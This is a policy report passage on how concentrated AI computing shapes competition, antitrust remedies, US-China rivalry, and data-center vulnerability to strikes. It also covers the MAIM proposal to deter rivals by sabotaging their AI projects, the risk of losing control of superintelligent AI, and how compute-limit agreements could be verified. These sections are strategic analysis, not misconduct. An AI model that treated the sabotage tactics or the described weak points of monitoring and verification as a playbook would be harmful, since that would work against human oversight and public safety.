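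Nvidia also has good reason to supply smaller customers. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft were the only buyers, they could push down its prices and gradually replace its chips with their own. But specialist clouds are less independent than they look, because hyperscalers are among their biggest customers. Microsoft, for example, is the listed tenant of CoreWeave's Helios site.

#### Competition at the frontier

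The strongest evidence that holding the largest sites does not shut out competitors is that owning the most computing has not produced a lasting lead in models. At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much computing as OpenAI used. Meta also owned more than OpenAI used, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described it as still trying to catch up. Anthropic had about a third less than OpenAI in December 2025, but in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

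Still, each of these competitors has access to at least hundreds of thousands of chips. The evidence shows vigorous competition among about five very well-funded developers, plus several Chinese ones that are somewhat behind, but it doesn't show that a sixth US company could join them today.

A fall in demand could also change the situation quickly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares AI with the railroads and warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. The risk seems real because AI developers and specialist clouds depend on outside money much more than Microsoft or Google does. If lenders took over a failed company's data center, the hyperscalers would be among the few buyers able to afford it.

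### What the authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report found that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the AI developers. In return they received shares of revenue, rights to be consulted, some exclusivity, and the developers' promises to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud.

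The staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it more expensive for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about those developers' technology and finances. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or propose new rules. The report's evidence predates the looser agreements of late 2025.

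In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and concluded that it could not investigate any of them as mergers. Its separate inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. It attributed this to technical obstacles, fees for moving data out, and the higher prices Microsoft charges for using its software on competing clouds. The group recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both companies, starting with investigations in early 2026.

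In November 2025, the European Commission opened its own investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which would subject them to stricter rules. It aimed to finish in about a year. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act also bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers.

The British and European cases are mainly about ordinary cloud computing, which companies use to store data and run software. The FTC report deals more directly with AI developers that depend on their rivals, but it was a study and imposed no requirements. Market pressure has probably loosened the AI partnerships more than regulators have. In November 2026, Wheeler was still calling for regulators to act.

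### Possible remedies

**Easier switching** has the most official support of any remedy and few disadvantages, but it would help AI developers less than ordinary cloud customers. Moving data costs little compared with a computing bill of $40 billion a year. Finding enough available chips elsewhere and adapting software to them are harder problems.

Limits on information and exclusivity would address the FTC's concerns more directly. Regulators could require a cloud company to keep a tenant's usage data from its own AI researchers, and could ban investments that stop a developer from buying computing elsewhere. Companies that already operate this way would have to change little. But violations would be hard to detect from outside, so regulators would need access to internal records.

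**Equal access** would require cloud companies to offer rivals computing on the same terms their own labs get. Equal terms are hard to define during a shortage. If Google had to share new TPUs in proportion to demand, every customer would have a reason to exaggerate its needs. A company might also build less if it couldn't be sure of using its own chips.

**Separating cloud companies from AI labs** would remove the conflict of interest entirely. But it would split up teams that work well together, such as Google's chip designers and model developers, and could weaken Nvidia's main competitor. The case for such a drastic step is weak while several strong developers are still competing.

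Merger control would matter most in a slump, when hyperscalers could try to buy failing developers or specialist cloud providers. Authorities could block such a purchase if another buyer existed. They would also need powers over partnerships that fall short of a merger, since the CMA found that it had no power over the three it reviewed.

Governments could provide chips to researchers and small companies through **public computing**. Existing projects are much smaller than the commercial sites. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which provide about 0.4% of Colossus 2's computing power. The European Union has proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five used B300s, they would together have 1.27 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 already has.

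Public computing could be very useful to universities and safety researchers, who rarely need the largest clusters. It would not create a new competitor to OpenAI or Google unless governments spent many times more, and even then they would have to buy most of their chips from the same few suppliers. For now, restricting exclusive deals and reviewing acquisitions closely look like better value, because they protect existing competition without the state having to pay for a gigawatt site.

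## What does the concentration mean for national security?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, but its developers seem to be only months ahead of China's. A lead in computing probably matters more for how widely a country can use AI than for whether it can build a good model. Large data centers are also vulnerable in a war. Iranian strikes put three Amazon data centers in the Gulf out of service in March 2026, and Amazon has been unable to restore some of what they hosted. Because gigawatt sites are few and visible, countries could check limits on them fairly easily, but no such limits between the United States and China were public by early December.

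### Does more computing give a lasting lead?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI is. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who call chips "the one and only physical basis" for AI development. The study also says that an early lead can grow, because better models bring in customers, revenue and better tools for building the next model.

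A lead in computing can be converted into time. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing and China about 10%, a ratio of 7.2. If China's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the largest site's has since 2024, it would reach today's US level after:

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.65 years, or about 20 months

If China's capacity only doubled each year, which may be more realistic given its chip shortage, it would need almost three years.

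The gap between the two countries' models appears to be smaller than that. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) cite two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who put it at a matter of months. There are several likely reasons:

- **Methods spread.** DeepSeek developed its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than US developers were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold.
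- **Models are easy to copy.** A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single portable drive. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which takes only ordinary access as a customer.
- **US companies don't pool their chips.** OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI computing in December 2025, roughly as much as all of China had. A Chinese government that gathered most of the country's chips for one project could therefore come close to the largest US developer, at least on paper.

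But a stolen model doesn't come with the computing power to run it. A country with a seventh of the chips can run roughly a seventh as many copies, which matters when armies, companies and laboratories all want AI agents working for them around the clock. Moonshot hit this limit and had to suspend new subscriptions to Kimi K3.

The main dispute is whether a short lead could become permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The country with the most chips could then run the most artificial researchers and might pull far ahead before anyone could respond.

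Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the US research organization RAND, doubts that any advance will be so sudden. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many small steps that help some fields much sooner than others. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make its designs. His RAND colleague Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries also compete on how well they withstand AI accidents and misuse, so a country that isn't first to develop advanced AI could still come out ahead.

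Experience so far fits Mazarr's view better, since a sevenfold lead in computing has come with only a small lead in models. But people still directed the research, so this experience is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems took over the research. Either way, the advantage comes from total computing capacity, and having two gigawatt sites while China has none adds little to that advantage.

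### How vulnerable are the sites?

Iran struck cloud data centers in the Gulf in 2026. In early March, drones "directly struck" two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain…*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

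Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data and computing resources that existed only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company is replacing the equipment and that most customers had already resumed work in other regions. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one failure doesn't stop everything, but the Bahrain strikes damaged several zones at once, and backups in other countries proved much more useful than the division into zones.

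These were ordinary cloud data centers, far smaller than a gigawatt site. A gigawatt site has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its cooling equipment and power supply are outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told the Financial Times that losing some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline. The usual fences and guards do little against aircraft. But the large US sites are much farther from any hostile military, so a similar attack is unlikely outside a major war.

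Damage to the power supply could stop a site for a long time even if every chip survived. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that delivery of large transformers in North America takes more than two years on average, and sometimes five. A site with its own gas turbines depends less on transformers but needs uninterrupted gas. Spare equipment and a second source of power reduce both risks, but they cost money, and companies in a hurry tend to leave them out.

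#### What the loss of a site would mean

Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have roughly 7% of the world's AI computing. If an attack or an accident destroyed both, the United States would lose about a tenth of its capacity (7% ÷ 72%), which is serious but less than it adds in a few months.

The loss could be far worse for a single company. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e in December 2025, and Anthropic used an estimated 1.19 million in total. If Anthropic was using the whole site, it depended on New Carlisle for about 40% of its computing. A country that relied on one developer for important military or public services would share that risk.

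#### Theft of models

A thief may be able to copy a model through an employee's account or a supplier's network without entering the data center. Arnold calls security at leading US labs "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider US labs easy targets for a well-resourced state.

Concentration could help protect AI models from theft, because a developer that trains at one site has fewer places to guard. But a model that serves millions of users has to run in many data centers, and each copy is another chance to steal it.

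#### The cost of building in a war zone

The strikes have made the Gulf a riskier place to invest. By mid-September, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at Stargate UAE, according to a Wall Street Journal article that MSN republished as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled how the war could affect returns there. In their short-war scenario, annual insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending, construction takes six months longer, and returns in the UAE fall slightly below those in the United States. In a long war, insurance costs 1%, construction takes a year longer, and the UAE drops to sixth of the ten countries they studied.

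For a $38 billion gigawatt site, those premiums would be $190 million and $380 million a year, which an owner could afford. But the study also cites a wartime quote of $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that were a yearly price, insuring the whole site would cost $1.9 billion a year, almost a quarter of the rent the site needs to break even.

### Could states deter each other by threatening these sites?

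*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country that alone had *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other country. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals can't trust promises that it would use such a system peacefully, so they would rather stop the project than wait.
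3. They would have the means to stop it, because advanced AI depends on sites that are too large and hot to put underground easily.
4. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for a monopoly in the first place.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and threats against other targets. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain what would provoke them, build data centers away from cities and allow inspections. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens as in nuclear deterrence.

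*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up making such threats even if no one adopts them as a policy.

#### Would the threat work?

Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The figures for the five largest sites support this objection:

1. They have 4.4 GW of the 15.7 GW of IT power in Epoch AI's database, or 28%.
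2. The database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, so the five have roughly 13%.
3. The United States has about 72%, so they account for roughly 18% of its total.

An attacker that destroyed all five data centers would still leave the United States with more than 80% of its AI computing and a very strong reason to retaliate. The five data centers' 18% share is a rough estimate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival only has to disrupt one dangerous project, not the whole industry. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even this would achieve more than a delay. Developers save their progress during a training run, so they could go back to the last good version. The essay also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could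 have reached.

A delay may still be very useful to the rival, which gains time to catch up or negotiate if the attacked country has to spend months repairing sites and improving security. But a government that believes it can win lasting dominance might accept a delay, so the threat of an attack would be weakest against the projects that rivals fear most.

#### When would a state attack?

A deterrent threat also needs a recognizable trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research on a large scale. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that the trigger doesn't have to be exact. US officials have never precisely defined which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, but other countries still seem reluctant to risk one.

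A satellite image can show that a site has grown, but not whether its chips are automating research or answering customers' questions. According to Arnold, a government might mistakenly attack because its rival has bought many chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough that came from a better method on existing chips. MIRI adds that the proposal is partly circular, because states would need inspections to know when to attack but are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack.

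Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on some rules. This is a good reason for governments to discuss what would alarm them, but a weaker reason to publicly promise attacks, since that would make it harder to back down after a false alarm.

Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI industry, while both disperse and protect their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends preparing to withstand disruption instead of racing for a first-mover advantage. MAIM, by contrast, works only if sites remain vulnerable, and few companies or governments would knowingly leave a $38 billion site exposed for the sake of stability.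 MAIM's supporters warn that a rival could see heavy protection as an escalation.

The war in the Gulf provides the only real example of such a threat. In April, the Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Iran was using an expensive American-backed project to gain leverage, not to slow AI progress. A ceasefire soon followed, but it is impossible to tell whether the threat contributed to it. At present, gaining leverage seems a more likely reason to attack a large site than stopping a training run.

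### Who has power over whom, the state or the companies?

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much pressure each side can put on the other. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

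The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful:

- In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.
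- On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The designation gives the government leverage as a customer. It can lose Anthropic military business, but it doesn't take away the company's chips or its use of New Carlisle. Anthropic still released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A rule that made Amazon choose between Anthropic and its own military contracts would be much more dangerous to Anthropic, which depends on rented computing. A developer that owned its sites would be harder to pressure this way.

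The companies have some power too, because the military depends on them, and a government that relies on a handful of developers can't easily replace one during a war. Kahn notes that the Pentagon's cloud program runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Several news organizations reported that US forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

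#### Powers over a site

The US government has stronger legal tools than a procurement ban. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could try to put the military's computing jobs ahead of other customers' jobs at a site such as Colossus 2. Taking over the site would be harder, because the government would have to pay compensation and would probably need authorization from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authorization.

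The government has also used its influence to help the companies, as the Justice Department did in the lawsuit over Colossus 2's turbines. When the government considers a company's data centers essential, the company has a strong argument against local regulators and neighbors, although the judge in that case was not persuaded.

Chinese companies are less able to refuse their government's demands. Arnold notes that the leading Chinese developers have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time. In the United States, Anthropic was able to sue the government and won one of two rulings. Concentration could weaken companies' ability to resist, because officials have fewer of them to persuade or intimidate. It also makes the government more dependent on each remaining company.

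### What does it mean for US allies?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large, publicly known group of AI chips in operation.

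Europe's share could be well below 5%. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a 5% share would have been 1 million, more than twice what New Carlisle had then. Either many European chips are in small or unreported data centers, or Europe has considerably less than 5%.

The study warns of several consequences for countries that depend on foreign computing:

- In a crisis, a supplier or its government could restrict access to AI that an ally's military and intelligence services use.
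- During a shortage, companies could give other customers priority or raise prices.
- If AI replaces many workers, a country could lose income tax without gaining any taxable AI business.
- Countries without computing would have less influence over international rules on safety and military use.

A government has some control over a data center on its own soil. It can tax the operator, inspect the site, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country. But hosting an American company's data center doesn't give the government the company's models, and even if it had them, they would soon fall behind without updates from abroad.

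Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that a country or group with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could gain leverage by threatening to take it offline, as oil producers have with oil. That seems optimistic, because Amazon's customers moved to other regions after the Gulf strikes, and a host that carried out the threat would probably not get another data center.

Other countries will need time to catch up. By the study's estimates, a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs a 100 MW site in the United States about $550 million over its life. If that cost grew in proportion to the site's capacity and the length of the delay, the extra 18 months in Germany would cost a gigawatt site more than $8 billion. The EU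 has received 76 expressions of interest in its planned gigafactories, but construction had not begun on any as of June.

The recommended solution is a loose coalition of democracies that share sites, electricity and capital. Allies would have something to offer, because the American lead depends on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The proposal's weak point is trust. By its own account, allied governments worry about how reliable the United States is. A coalition built mainly on American chips and models would only slightly reduce their dependence on the United States. Allies that can't build frontier sites could still protect themselves by using several suppliers and keeping enough computing at home for essential services.

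### Would large sites make an agreement easier to check?

An agreement to limit AI could restrict computing, training runs or particular capabilities. Computing is the easiest to check, because chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and large groups of them need conspicuous buildings. MIRI therefore suggests limiting chip production or the concentration of chips in data centers, well before an AI system becomes dangerous. These limits would catch problems earlier but also rule out many harmless uses.

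How much an agreement covers depends on the threshold:

| Rule applies to | Coverage in late 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with at least 1 GW of IT power | 2 sites, about 7% of the world's AI computing | All sites in China and nearly all those elsewhere |
| Every site in Epoch AI's database | 99 sites, about 46% | Older, smaller and undiscovered sites |
| Leading AI chips whose owners researchers have traced | About 78% of those chips | Smuggled chips and others with unknown owners |

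A limit only on gigawatt sites would be easy to monitor but almost useless, because a company could build several 900 MW sites instead. It would also affect only American companies at first. Later, a limit measured in megawatts would be harder on China, because a gigawatt with the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus provides only about 40% as much computing as one at Colossus 2. A limit measured in H100e would treat the two countries more equally, but inspectors would have to know which chips each site contains.

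#### What would escape

Small sites are the most obvious gap. A hidden site with 10 MW of IT power and current Nvidia chips would have about 11,500 H100e. Running at 35% of peak speed, it would need about two years to repeat the training of Grok 4, which took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Ten such sites working together could do it in about ten weeks, if the slow connections between them were good enough for a model of that size. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so any fixed limit would become less effective over time.

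Tracking chips from the factory would close part of this gap, because an inspector could ask where each one went. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that verify their own location and AI systems that inspect data centers. An AI inspector could in principle confirm that a site follows the rules without revealing trade secrets to a foreign government. Both ideas are at an early stage, and neither would account for chips that had already disappeared.

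Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. The same site can train a new model one week and serve customers the next, and inspectors can't reliably tell which from its power use alone. To enforce any agreement that restricts training but permits ordinary use, they would therefore need access to the site or trustworthy records of the work done there.

Measures that protect sites from attack can make such an agreement harder to verify. Spreading computing over many places, as the UAE is reportedly considering, leaves inspectors with more sites to visit and more places where chips could go missing. Governments that want both safety from attack and effective inspections would have to declare every site, including small ones.

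#### The US-China talks

The United States and China are still far from an agreement of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China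 leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

A promise about military decisions is very hard to verify because it concerns procedures inside a command system that outsiders cannot see. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term. If one government saw a rival's site expand suddenly or its own data centers fail without explanation, it could ask about it before assuming hostile intent. The other side could still hide what it wanted to, but the channel could prevent some of the false alarms that make threats of sabotage so dangerous.
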